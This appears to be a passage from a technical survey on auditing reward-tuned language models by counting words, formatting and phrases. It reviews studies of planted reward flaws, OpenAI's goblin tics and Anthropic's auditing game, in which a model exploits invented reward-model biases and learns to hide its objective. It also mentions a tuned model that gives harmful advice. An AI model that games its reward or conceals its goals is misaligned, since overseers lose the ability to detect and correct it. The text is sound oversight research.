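Here $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, and $H_{1,i}$ and $H_{2,i}$ measure how uncertain each model is. The score is high where both models are confident but disagree. At the highest-scoring positions, each model continued the response 20 times, and a language model then described the differences.

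The differences were mostly in formatting. At one position in a mathematics answer, the newer Gemini always opened an equation with two dollar signs, while the older version always used a single dollar sign. At another position, the newer version began a section with a Markdown heading in all 20 continuations, while the older version used bold text in all 20. Simple pattern counts would detect both differences. The older version also gave a section almost the same heading, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)", in 18 of 20 continuations, while the newer version varied it. Counting repeated headings would reveal this, but fewer auditors would think to do it.

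### Openers and stock phrases

Openers are the clearest case of a describer missing something easy to count. Jiang and colleagues' feature method found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often began with an eager phrase such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", 50.9 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. A table of first words would have put this habit at the top. The clustering describer came closest with "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", for which the gap was 13.1 points. The summarizing describer didn't report the openers, and its one valid hypothesis about Gemini 2.5 Pro was that the model used memorable analogies.

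The describers did better on how responses ended. The feature method and the clustering describer both found that Grok-4 tended to close with an offer of further help, with gaps of 46.3 and 46.1 points. Counting phrases such as "let me know" would probably show this too, though nobody tested it.

In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B against LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text and whose language component was tuned from Vicuna-7B. The largest difference the feature method found was that LLaVA-Next appealed to common knowledge or consensus more often, by 15.9 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe nonsensical insertions of words such as "everybody" and "nobody", with a gap of 8.6 points. The first description makes a glitch sound like a style of argument. A word list would have shown "everybody" and "nobody", and reading a few responses would have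 shown that the words didn't belong there.

In 10,000 of the examples used to train Tülu 3, the feature method also found that answers to certain mathematics prompts tended to contain the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find this link. Tülu 3 had learned the phrase, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it. Given enough mathematics prompts, the phrase would rank highly in a log-odds list of five-word phrases from the two models' answers.

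Finding out when Tülu 3 uses the phrase takes more work. Jiang and colleagues varied the prompts and found that multi-part problems with a named character could trigger it, even in some coding questions. An auditor could get the same result by counting the phrase separately for each kind of prompt, but would first have to think of grouping the prompts that way.

### Harmful advice and invented facts

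Counts are much less useful for rare, harmful content. The describer's hypothesis about the tuned Qwen model's harmful advice was accurate but applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs. The feature method proposed a wider description, that the model gave counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often in an oversimplified or overconfident way. This description applied to 17.2% of pairs and was 96.5% accurate.

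A word list would probably have missed the harmful advice. Suppose 34 of the tuned model's 1,000 answers gave harmful advice, all 34 contained the same word, and only three of the starting model's answers contained it. The word's z-score, based on the number of answers containing it, would be about 4.1, below the 4.6 needed for a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In practice, harmful advice about loans and harmful advice about medicine have few words in common, so the evidence for any single word would be even weaker.

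The describer also hypothesized that the tuned Qwen and Gemma models invented facts. This hypothesis had a frequency of 39.1% and an accuracy of 71.3% for Qwen, and 26.5% and 72.0% for Gemma. Word and style counts could not establish this, and the judge's verdicts are only weak evidence, so people need to check these hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues had instructed the judge to use only the texts it was given and no outside knowledge, so it could recognize contradictions and implausible details but could not reliably check facts.

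A count could have produced the findings that Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting. The harmful advice is the best evidence that a describer can find more than a count can, because the researchers knew what the model had learned in training and could check the hypothesis against it.

### An assumption that rarely reached the text

Kempf and colleagues investigated why neither method had found the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. They first ruled out a failure of training, because the model's answers to prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" reflected the assumption.

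They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. For each of these, they drew 200 responses from the models before and after tuning. Judges found that fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed the user was female, with no significant difference between the two models. A larger test with 513 top-rated prompts, chosen from 19,855, gave the same result.

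At a rate of 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would produce about four responses that assumed a female reader in a data set of 1,000, and the starting model would produce about as many. No method that works from such texts, including the four baselines, could find the assumption. With better prompts, a simple count might have been enough. When asked for safety tips for Morocco, the tuned model assumed a female reader in 30% of its answers, for example with "As a woman, be especially mindful". An auditor who suspected the assumption could write 100 prompts about clothes and travel and count such phrases.

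### Telling models apart by words or formatting alone

Another way to judge what word counts can detect is to remove parts of the text and test whether a program can still identify the model that wrote it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* with five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek), four smaller chat models and the base versions of those four. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. The table shows the percentage of responses it classified correctly.

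| What the classifier received | Five chatbots | Four smaller chat models | Their raw versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Words in random order, no punctuation | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

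Word frequencies therefore capture most of what distinguishes these models, which is encouraging for word lists. The classifier in the table is a large neural network, but a much simpler one did nearly as well. It added up a weight for each word and two-word phrase, and identified the correct chatbot out of five 85.5% of the time. Its largest weights also form a readable list, with "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. In *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues similarly found that simple classifiers based on short word sequences and parts of speech were very good at separating machine-written text from human writing.

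Formatting alone identified the chat models about three quarters of the time but helped little with the raw ones. This is consistent with most formatting habits coming from chat training, although the tasks also differed, since the raw models were continuing web pages while the chat models were answering questions. The first token of a response alone identified the chat models with about 50% accuracy, which supports counting openers.

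Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases that meaning matters more than exact wording. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because a paraphrase can keep the original's length, order of points and lists, and they trained a new classifier on the paraphrased texts. The summaries are better evidence, since each is a single paragraph. Accuracy on the summaries was 58.1%, where guessing gives 20%, which suggests that the chatbots differ in what they write about. Topic models or a describer might detect this difference where a count of exact words would not.

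An audit would usually be harder than telling two companies' chatbots apart, because the versions of a model before and after tuning are more alike. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier told the 14-billion-parameter chat model from the 32-billion one only 63.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It told a raw Qwen model from its chat version 96.8% of the time. For reward tuning that starts from a chat model, accuracy could fall anywhere between these two figures.

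### Predicting clicks, ratings and parties

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, ran a larger comparison of methods, though not on language models' outputs. The task was to find properties of a text that predict a label: which of two headlines drew more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, or which party a member of Congress belonged to. In principle the label could be which model wrote a response, but they didn't test this.

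Their method learns sparse features from embeddings of the texts, selects those that best predict the label and has GPT-4o describe each in words. They compared it with three others:

- BERTopic clusters the texts, and a language model labels the clusters.
- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the label and has a language model describe its units.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses, so it is the closest to a describer.

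Each method produced 20 hypotheses per data set. A language model recorded which of them held for each new text, and Movva and colleagues counted how many helped predict the label once the other 19 were taken into account.

| Significant hypotheses, out of 20 | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
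| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

BERTopic succeeded only once on headlines, which matters for auditing because the two headlines in each pair were written for the same article, just as two policies' responses answer the same prompt. Differences in subject therefore could not help much. On reviews and speeches, where subjects vary freely, BERTopic did about as well as the two language-model methods. Those methods also did worst on headlines, so the shared subject may not be the whole explanation, but the pattern is what we would expect from the bread and tax example. At recovering known topics of bills in Congress, BERTopic came close to the feature method and did far better than the other two.

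The speeches also come closest to a direct comparison between word counts and verbal hypotheses. An earlier study had listed 300 two- and three-word phrases typical of one party or the other. Movva and colleagues used counts of these phrases to predict a speaker's party, and measured accuracy as the probability that a random speech from one party scores higher than one from the other. The phrases alone reached 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Adding 33 hypotheses from the feature method raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant alongside the phrase counts.

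So the hypotheses captured something that the phrases did not. For example, the phrase "oil companies" is typical of Democrats, but the hypothesis was that the speaker criticizes oil companies. The comparison puts word counts at a disadvantage, though, because it used a ready-made list with no single words. A classifier that used the whole vocabulary, like the simple one that Sun and colleagues trained, might have narrowed the gap.

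Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the mixed record of sparse-autoencoder features by arguing that they are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has named in advance. When the concept is already known, such as whether a text mentions dogs, simpler methods have often detected it better. Two of the researchers led the study of headlines and speeches, so they have a stake in the claim about discovery, but the distinction is useful in an audit. Once any method has suggested that a policy uses more tables, a pattern count is the better way to measure the change. A word list can also lead to discoveries if the change shows up in particular words.

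### A model learning to play Diplomacy

A hypothesis can impress experts without helping anyone recognize the change it describes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal. The reward came from a fixed formula based mainly on territory, so there was no reward model, but the aim was still to describe how training changed the outputs.

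The comparison covered three sources of hypotheses. In the first, a language model summarized each game and then each batch of games, and another model proposed what had changed during training. The second used single sparse-autoencoder features that became more or less active during training. In the third, a language model grouped related features and described what each group had in common.

Three developers of the training environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth exploring further, without knowing its source. The summarizer's hypotheses had the highest average score, 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.85 for grouped features and 0.63 for single features.

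The ranking reversed when the hypotheses were tested for usefulness. Language-model judges read two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and tried to pick the later one with and without a hypothesis to guide them. Yan and colleagues found that 26 of 29 grouped features significantly improved the judges' accuracy, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summarizer.

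However, the design of this test could favour the features. For a hypothesis that the model increasingly plays Napoleon, the researchers took the late excerpt from passages where the corresponding features were active and the early one at random. A judge who picks the excerpt with royal titles will be right even if such titles were equally common throughout training. The excerpts were also too short to show the long-term strategies that the summarizer tended to describe. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random instead, the average gain in accuracy stayed at 8.3 percentage points for the summarizer's hypotheses and fell from 8.0 to 7.0 for the features, so the choice of excerpts seems to have mattered little on average. With either choice, the summarizer's hypotheses helped about as much on average as the features did, which the counts of significant hypotheses do not show.

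In a study with 32 human participants, accuracy rose above the baseline for 7 of 12 grouped features and 1 of 6 summarizer hypotheses. The best feature, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised accuracy by 52 points, while one about negotiating in foreign languages lowered it by 28. The 277 responses were spread over 18 hypotheses, about 15 each, so individual results are very uncertain. Together, they still show that a plausible description can fail to help and may even mislead.

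Many of the features correspond to words that are easy to count. The paper's three examples of grouped features concern self-corrections beginning with "Wait", an imperial persona with royal titles, and questions that gather intelligence. Yan and colleagues checked some features by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 list 20 to 50 keywords for each and then counting those keywords. The counts correlated strongly with the features' activity over training. They did not try a log-odds list comparing early and late messages, but it would probably have found the royal titles without any features.

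In two other cases, a count would have been enough to reveal the change. One training run improved while another stalled. A feature linked to the command that ends a phase of the game distinguished the two runs from step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. Counting how often each run issued that command would presumably have distinguished them just as early.

The other case involved duplicate messages. The reward formula gave the model 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, and late in training it began sending the same message repeatedly. While reading these messages, the researchers noticed that the model had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword matching confirmed that both kinds of duplicate had become more common. A program that counts exact repeats within a game would find them directly, but someone has to think of looking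 for repeats. The researchers had a reason to look because a feature had become more active during training.

### What the methods cost

Features save more tokens relative to describers when an auditor compares more models, because features can be stored and reused, while describers have to process the responses again for every comparison. When Jiang and colleagues compared ten models, their feature method used 3.5 million tokens and the two describers used 25.3 million and 27.5 million. The difference was much smaller when they compared only LLaVA-Next and Vicuna. The feature method used 0.7 million tokens and the describers used 1.7 million and 1.3 million. An audit of one tuned policy resembles this two-model comparison.

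Movva and colleagues report running times and costs for the congressional speeches, at January 2025 prices. BERTopic took 3 minutes and cost $0.19, compared with 18 minutes and $1.29 for their own method, almost 10 hours and $11.02 for HypoGeniC, and about 15 hours and $69.92 for NLParam. The two slowest methods also used fewer speeches, 20,000 instead of 114,000. Word and style counts use no language-model tokens, so there is little reason to leave them out, even when a describer is affordable.

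### Which method suits which change

The table below summarizes how likely each method is to reveal a given kind of change. "E" marks a cell based on evidence from at least one study, and "R" marks one based on reasoning about how the method works. Much of the evidence comes from a single study, and some of it concerns differences between separate models or human writers rather than a policy before and after tuning. "If anticipated" means someone has to choose the right count in advance.

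| Kind of change | Word list | Style counts | Topic model | Clustering of responses | Describer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter answers | No (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) | Unlikely (R) | Yes (E) |
| Tables, lists and headings | Only if markup is kept (R) | Yes (E) | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Yes, sometimes vaguely (E) |
| Openers and stock phrases | Yes (E) | If anticipated (E) | Unlikely (R) | Unlikely (R) | Sometimes (E) |
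| New subjects | Yes (E) | If anticipated (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) |
| Tone or manner of reasoning | Hints only (R) | Partly (E) | Unlikely (R) | Rarely, unless filtered for style (E) | Yes (E) |
| Repeated messages or sentences | Unlikely (R) | If anticipated (E) | No (R) | Possibly (R) | Yes (E) |
| Harmful advice in a few answers | Unlikely (R) | No (R) | Unlikely (R) | Possibly (R) | Yes (E) |
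| Invented facts | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Sometimes, but needs checking (E) |
| An assumption that rarely reaches the text | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (E) |

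## When a counted difference points to a flaw in the reward

A count can show that tuning changed a policy's writing without showing why. In the invented data, the share of responses with a bullet list rose from 18% to 64%. To blame this on a flaw in the reward, an auditor has to support four claims:

1. Lists became more common after tuning.
2. Longer answers, the choice of prompts and chance do not explain the increase.
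3. The reward model gives a response a higher score with a list than with the same content in plain prose.
4. The list does not make the answer better.

Counting the responses can support the first two claims, but testing the third requires access to the reward model, and testing the fourth requires human raters. If the first three are true and people like the lists, tuning has worked as intended.

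### Habits that grow under any reward

Paired intervals and comparisons at similar length account for differences in prompts and length, and for chance in which prompts were sampled. But they can't rule out that training amplified a habit the reward doesn't favour.

The best evidence that this happens comes from rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Before this training, the model already often wrote its solutions as Python-like code that it never ran. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of such solutions rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. An auditor who saw only this increase could easily conclude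 that the reward favoured code.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the change to the training algorithm, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two rival explanations for the gain in accuracy. One is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that the model was already strong and the algorithm's bias is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open, but the code style became more common whichever explanation is right.

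A control run can test for this kind of drift. The developer trains the same starting policy on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with a different reward. If lists rise from 18% to 30% under a random reward and to 64% under the real one, only 34 of the 46 points need to be explained by what the real reward favours. An even better control removes only the suspected preference from the reward.

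*Mirage or Method?* (2025) counts how often a Qwen2.5-7B model used code on logic puzzles before and after training with different rewards. Rewarding correct answers made code less common, while random rewards and rewards for format had no significant effect. These controls make it reasonable to attribute the drop to the reward for correct answers.

Each reward also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the paired interval for bullet lists treats the two policies as fixed and doesn't measure variation between runs. If three runs with the same reward gave list rates of 64%, 41% and 22%, much of the increase in the first run would be luck. Repeated training is expensive, and usually only the developer can do it.

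### Scoring the same text with and without the feature

Comparing a reward model's average score for responses with lists to its average for those without can mislead an auditor about whether the model favours lists. As *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains, responses with lists may also be longer, better organized or about easier subjects, so the gap between the averages can be large even if the model ignores lists.

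The remedy is to score the same response with and without the feature. A program can delete an emoji or an opener such as "Certainly!" and leave everything else unchanged. Changing the tone or turning a list into prose usually takes a language model, which tends to make other changes too.

In one of their tests, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typing errors to those that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel costs two points. Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, to restore the feature, and then compare the two rewrites:

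$$\hat\delta = R(x,\,y_{\text{restored}}) - R(x,\,y_{\text{removed}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $x$ the prompt, $y_{\text{removed}}$ the response after GPT-4o removes the feature, and $y_{\text{restored}}$ that version after GPT-4o puts the feature back. The restored review also scored −5.6, which correctly gives a difference of zero. The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that they affect the reward additively. It costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

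On several leading reward models, this method found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. But some of it seems to be real. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote each response twice, and their reward models still tended to prefer the longer version.

Reber and colleagues also point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can change the reward by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it. To explain a shift, an auditor should give more weight to the effect of adding the feature, because most of the starting policy's responses don't have it.

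The size of the effect matters as well. The formula for ideal tuning, given at the start, implies that a reward difference of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a feature by roughly $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The odds of a list rose from 0.18/0.82 to 0.64/0.36, or about 8.1 times. With $\beta = 0.25$, the reward model would have to favour lists by

$$\delta = 0.25 \times \log 8.1 \approx 0.52$$

If matched texts show a preference of only 0.05, the formula predicts that lists will rise from 18% to about 21%, so something else must explain most of the increase. Real training doesn't reach the ideal outcome exactly, but it would be hard to attribute a tenfold gap to that.

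*DynaCF* (2026) uses matched texts for a stricter test. It takes a response that the reward model prefers to another, neutralizes its formatting, wordiness or tone, and checks whether the preference flips. If it does, the preference depended on that surface feature.

An auditor can also start from the reward model and use its possible flaws to decide what to count. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and keeps those that survive tests on altered texts. It found six candidate flaws in one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. An auditor could write a style count for each and run it on the outputs of a policy tuned against that model.

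### Asking people about the same pairs

People need to judge the matched texts too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that a reward model's choice within a pair differed from that of most human raters on about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vague claims. An increase in jargon is therefore much stronger evidence of a flawed reward than an increase in lists.

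In 2,500 examples from the data used to train these reward models, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may therefore have learned a slight tendency from the human choices and amplified it.

A language model is a poor substitute for human raters here. When one version of an answer agreed excessively with the user, language-model judges preferred it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An auditor who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that excessive agreement makes answers better.

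Human ratings are precise only when there are many of them. With 100 pairs, a 95% interval extends about ten percentage points to either side, and even the roughly 4,000 ratings in Juzek and Ward's experiment were not enough to settle whether there was a slight preference. The result may also depend on the prompt, since a list that helps in installation instructions would be out of place in a letter of condolence.

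### OpenAI and the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin" shows how these pieces of evidence fit together. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither figure seemed especially alarming at the time.

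So a person had to suggest the word before anyone counted it. Counting every word could have revealed it without that suggestion, but only in a very large sample. If one response in 10,000 mentioned goblins before the launch, the auditor would need about 280,000 responses from each model for a 175% increase to reach a z-score of 4.6, the threshold for a full word list. With 1,000 responses from each, "goblin" might not appear at all.

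With GPT-5.4, the creatures became more common still, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the 78-fold difference in rates mentioned earlier:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

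This difference alone does not show that the reward is flawed. OpenAI says the habit comes partly from the Nerdy instructions, which called for playful language. People who choose that personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets. Comparing outputs for the same task removes most differences in subject, but the outputs still differed in more than these words. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and this reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would have shown whether the word itself raised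 the score, but OpenAI describes no such test.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also spread to responses without them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The habit could still be concentrated in Nerdy responses, because if both rates triple, the Nerdy rate is still 78 times the other. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were then used as sample answers for further training.

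A search of the sample answers used for GPT-5.5 found many with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A rise in "frog" might only have reflected more questions about frogs. Someone has to read the sentences to distinguish a frog in a biology answer from one in a forced metaphor, since both add equally to the count.

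In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data containing the creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. These events fit OpenAI's explanation, but the strongest confirmation would come from two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such runs.

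It is also not obvious that goblins make answers worse. OpenAI admits that a single "little goblin" could be charming, so raters who compare one pair of answers might even prefer the answer that contains it. The habit becomes tiresome with repetition, which an auditor could measure by showing each rater ten answers in a row from the same policy.

### Planting a flaw and dating its effects

OpenAI had to infer the flaw, but Wang and colleagues knew the cause in their experiments because they planted the flaw themselves. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one language-model judge scores each response against a written rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if it detects a feature the researchers chose. CHERRL records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see how much of a rise in reward comes from the bonus.

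They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six runs. For each of these, they dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature both passed their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

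The table gives these steps, along with the estimates of two automatic detectors that did not know about the bonus.

| Planted preference | Tasks | Exploitation began at step | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| A set format | Instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
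| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The timing varied widely, even though the bonus was always the same size. An auditor who compared the starting policy with the policy at step 200 would have found only three of the six habits. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy learns a preference sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good answers. Self-praise took longest to spread, and early in training its odds were a little over half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. The odds of each other feature were roughly equal in the two groups. Six runs are too few to settle this, but the pattern makes sense because the rest of the reward would discourage a feature that is more common in bad answers.

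Exploitation also began earlier when the bonus was larger. For the chosen words in health answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also trained control policies without any bonus. On a health benchmark, the starting policy scored 42.8, the control 47.4, and the policy rewarded for certain words 44.4. The bonus therefore removed about two thirds of the gain that training produced without it. An auditor who compared the rewarded policy only with the starting policy would see an improvement and might decide that the bonus did no harm.

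The result also depends on the benchmark. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the starting policy's 10.3 and the control's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same habits.

Their measure of real quality is itself a language model's score. To check it, two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the automatic ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic scores are accurate enough to detect large losses of quality, but perhaps not small ones.

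### An agent that can count

The agent in the table could read responses from any training step, check which words went with high scores, write and run Python programs, and keep track of its hypotheses. It was given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. It detected the exploitation in all six runs. The fixed monitor was a language model that read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time, and could not run programs. It missed the exploitation in three runs, and a second version that was also given the scores missed it in the same three.

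The monitor read each step on its own, so it could not detect that a closing such as "feel free to ask" was becoming more common, just as a describer that reads one pair at a time can miss a repeated opener. Several versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent that could write programs, also detected all six cases but were less accurate about when exploitation began.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of counting, however. The agent processed about 1.7 million tokens per run and the fixed monitor about 0.1 million, so part of the agent's advantage may come from reading more. All six runs also contained real exploitation, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Testing the agent on runs with no planted flaw would be cheap, at about five cents per run.

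The agents were better at identifying when a shift happened than what it was. In the health run with planted self-praise, one version of the agent got the timing wrong by only one step but described the problem as a format template. In the run that rewarded certain words in health answers, another version reported inflated length, even though its evidence was the phrase "feel free". A developer who acted on either description could fix the wrong part of the reward.

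### Where counts were enough and where someone had to read

Wang and colleagues describe four searches in detail. In one, the health run with planted words, the agent sampled responses from early, middle and late in training and noticed "feel free" in the closing lines. It counted the phrase at widely spaced steps to find the stretch where it became common, then counted it every few steps within that stretch. It arrived at step 91, which matched the reference value.

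Counting also worked for the planted words in the instruction tasks. The agent noticed words related to "empower", counted them across training and found that they were increasingly associated with high scores. It estimated step 115, one step before the reference. Nobody had told it which words to look for in either case.

Self-praise was harder to count because a policy can claim in many ways that its answer meets every requirement. The agent therefore relied more on reading high-scoring responses and comparing early ones with late ones. Its estimate, step 480, was two steps late. Once a reader has described such a pattern, counting typical phrases can measure much of it, but counts of single words would not have revealed it so clearly.

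The planted three-part format presents a different difficulty, because ordinary answers often contain three numbered points. To determine when the exploitation occurred, Wang and colleagues had to write a rule that recognized three headed sections but ignored plain lists of three. A simpler count of lists would have included normal formatting too.

In the fourth search, an agent using a different model compared the first step of training with the last, saw that "empower" had become dominant, and reported step 631 as the start of the shift, more than 500 steps too late. The shift was real, but the agent had no evidence about when it began. An auditor who wants to connect a habit to a particular change in the reward needs counts from several points in training, because a habit that started before the change can't have come from it.

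### Habits that appear only on some prompts

Many possible flaws affect only one kind of prompt. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) built the auditing game mentioned earlier around 52 invented reward-model biases, including the preference for chocolate in recipes. Fifteen of them each apply to a single programming language, such as Python or SQL, and nine each apply to a single human language other than English. Others concern law, sport, travel or poems. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

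They measured each habit only where it could occur:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{responses that show the habit}}{\text{responses in which the habit could apply}}$$

For chocolate, the rate is calculated only over responses that contain a recipe. The average rate for the 47 trained biases was 23% in the original model and 37% at the end of training. Some recipes need chocolate, so the original rate is above zero, and a rate of 37% is evidence of a change only when compared with the original model's rate.

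An average over all prompts can hide such a habit. One of the biases favours asking users about their favourite sports teams. Suppose that 40 of an auditor's 1,000 prompts are about sport, and that tuning raises the share of sports answers ending with a question from 30% to 90%. If the share stays at 30% on other prompts, the overall share rises only to 32.4%, a change that can be hard to distinguish from chance because the two policies often differ randomly on individual prompts.

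| Invented data | Sports prompts | Other prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Starting policy ends with a question | 12 | 288 | 300 |
| Tuned policy ends with a question | 36 | 288 | 324 |
| Only the tuned policy does | 25 | 202 | 227 |
| Only the starting policy does | 1 | 202 | 203 |
| Standard deviations from an even split | 4.7 | 0 | 1.2 |

Over all prompts, the increase is only 2.4 percentage points, because sports prompts, where the increase is 60 points, make up 4% of the total. The other prompts add nothing to the net difference but account for 404 of the 430 prompts on which the policies disagree. McNemar's test over all prompts gives 24/√430, or 1.2 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Within the sports prompts it gives 24/√26, or 4.7 standard deviations. This would pass a Bonferroni correction even if the auditor tested 100 style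 counts in each of 20 groups of prompts, which would require about 4.2.

Clustering is well suited to forming these groups because it tends to sort texts by subject, and the groups should differ by subject. The same tendency is a drawback when an auditor is looking for a change of style. The auditor should cluster only the prompts, so that both responses to a prompt always fall in the same group.

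An auditor will still learn little from a group with only three or four prompts. One who already suspects a habit would do better to write more prompts where it would apply. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated Anthropic's training on a Llama model and tested ten of the biases with 100 prompts each, chosen so that the bias clearly applied. With 100 sports prompts and the same rates as in the table, the increase in closing questions would be about 7.4 standard deviations from chance.

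Some of the planted biases are penalties, for example on advising users to see a doctor, so the auditor should also look for features that became rarer. Others depend on what the response mentions, such as one that favours giving a country's population whenever the country comes up. If tuning also makes the policy mention more countries, the denominator of the exploitation rate changes, so the auditor should report both the number of countries mentioned and the share with a population figure.

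A habit that the auditor measures correctly can still have a surprising cause. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing how it was trained. Some noticed that it kept adding populations and atomic numbers in brackets, and spent time searching the numbers for coded messages. The three teams that could search the training data found the explanation. The fourth team never found it, and could only question the model, which had learned to hide its objective.

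A feature can become more common during training even if the reward does not favour it. Marks and colleagues did not reward five of the biases in the final training, yet the average exploitation rate for these five rose from 17% to 45%, apparently because the model's training text said that reward models score such features highly. The duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy also spread without earning any reward. In such cases, scoring matched texts would correctly show that the reward does not favour the feature, and the auditor would have to look for the flaw among the other habits that grew during the same training.
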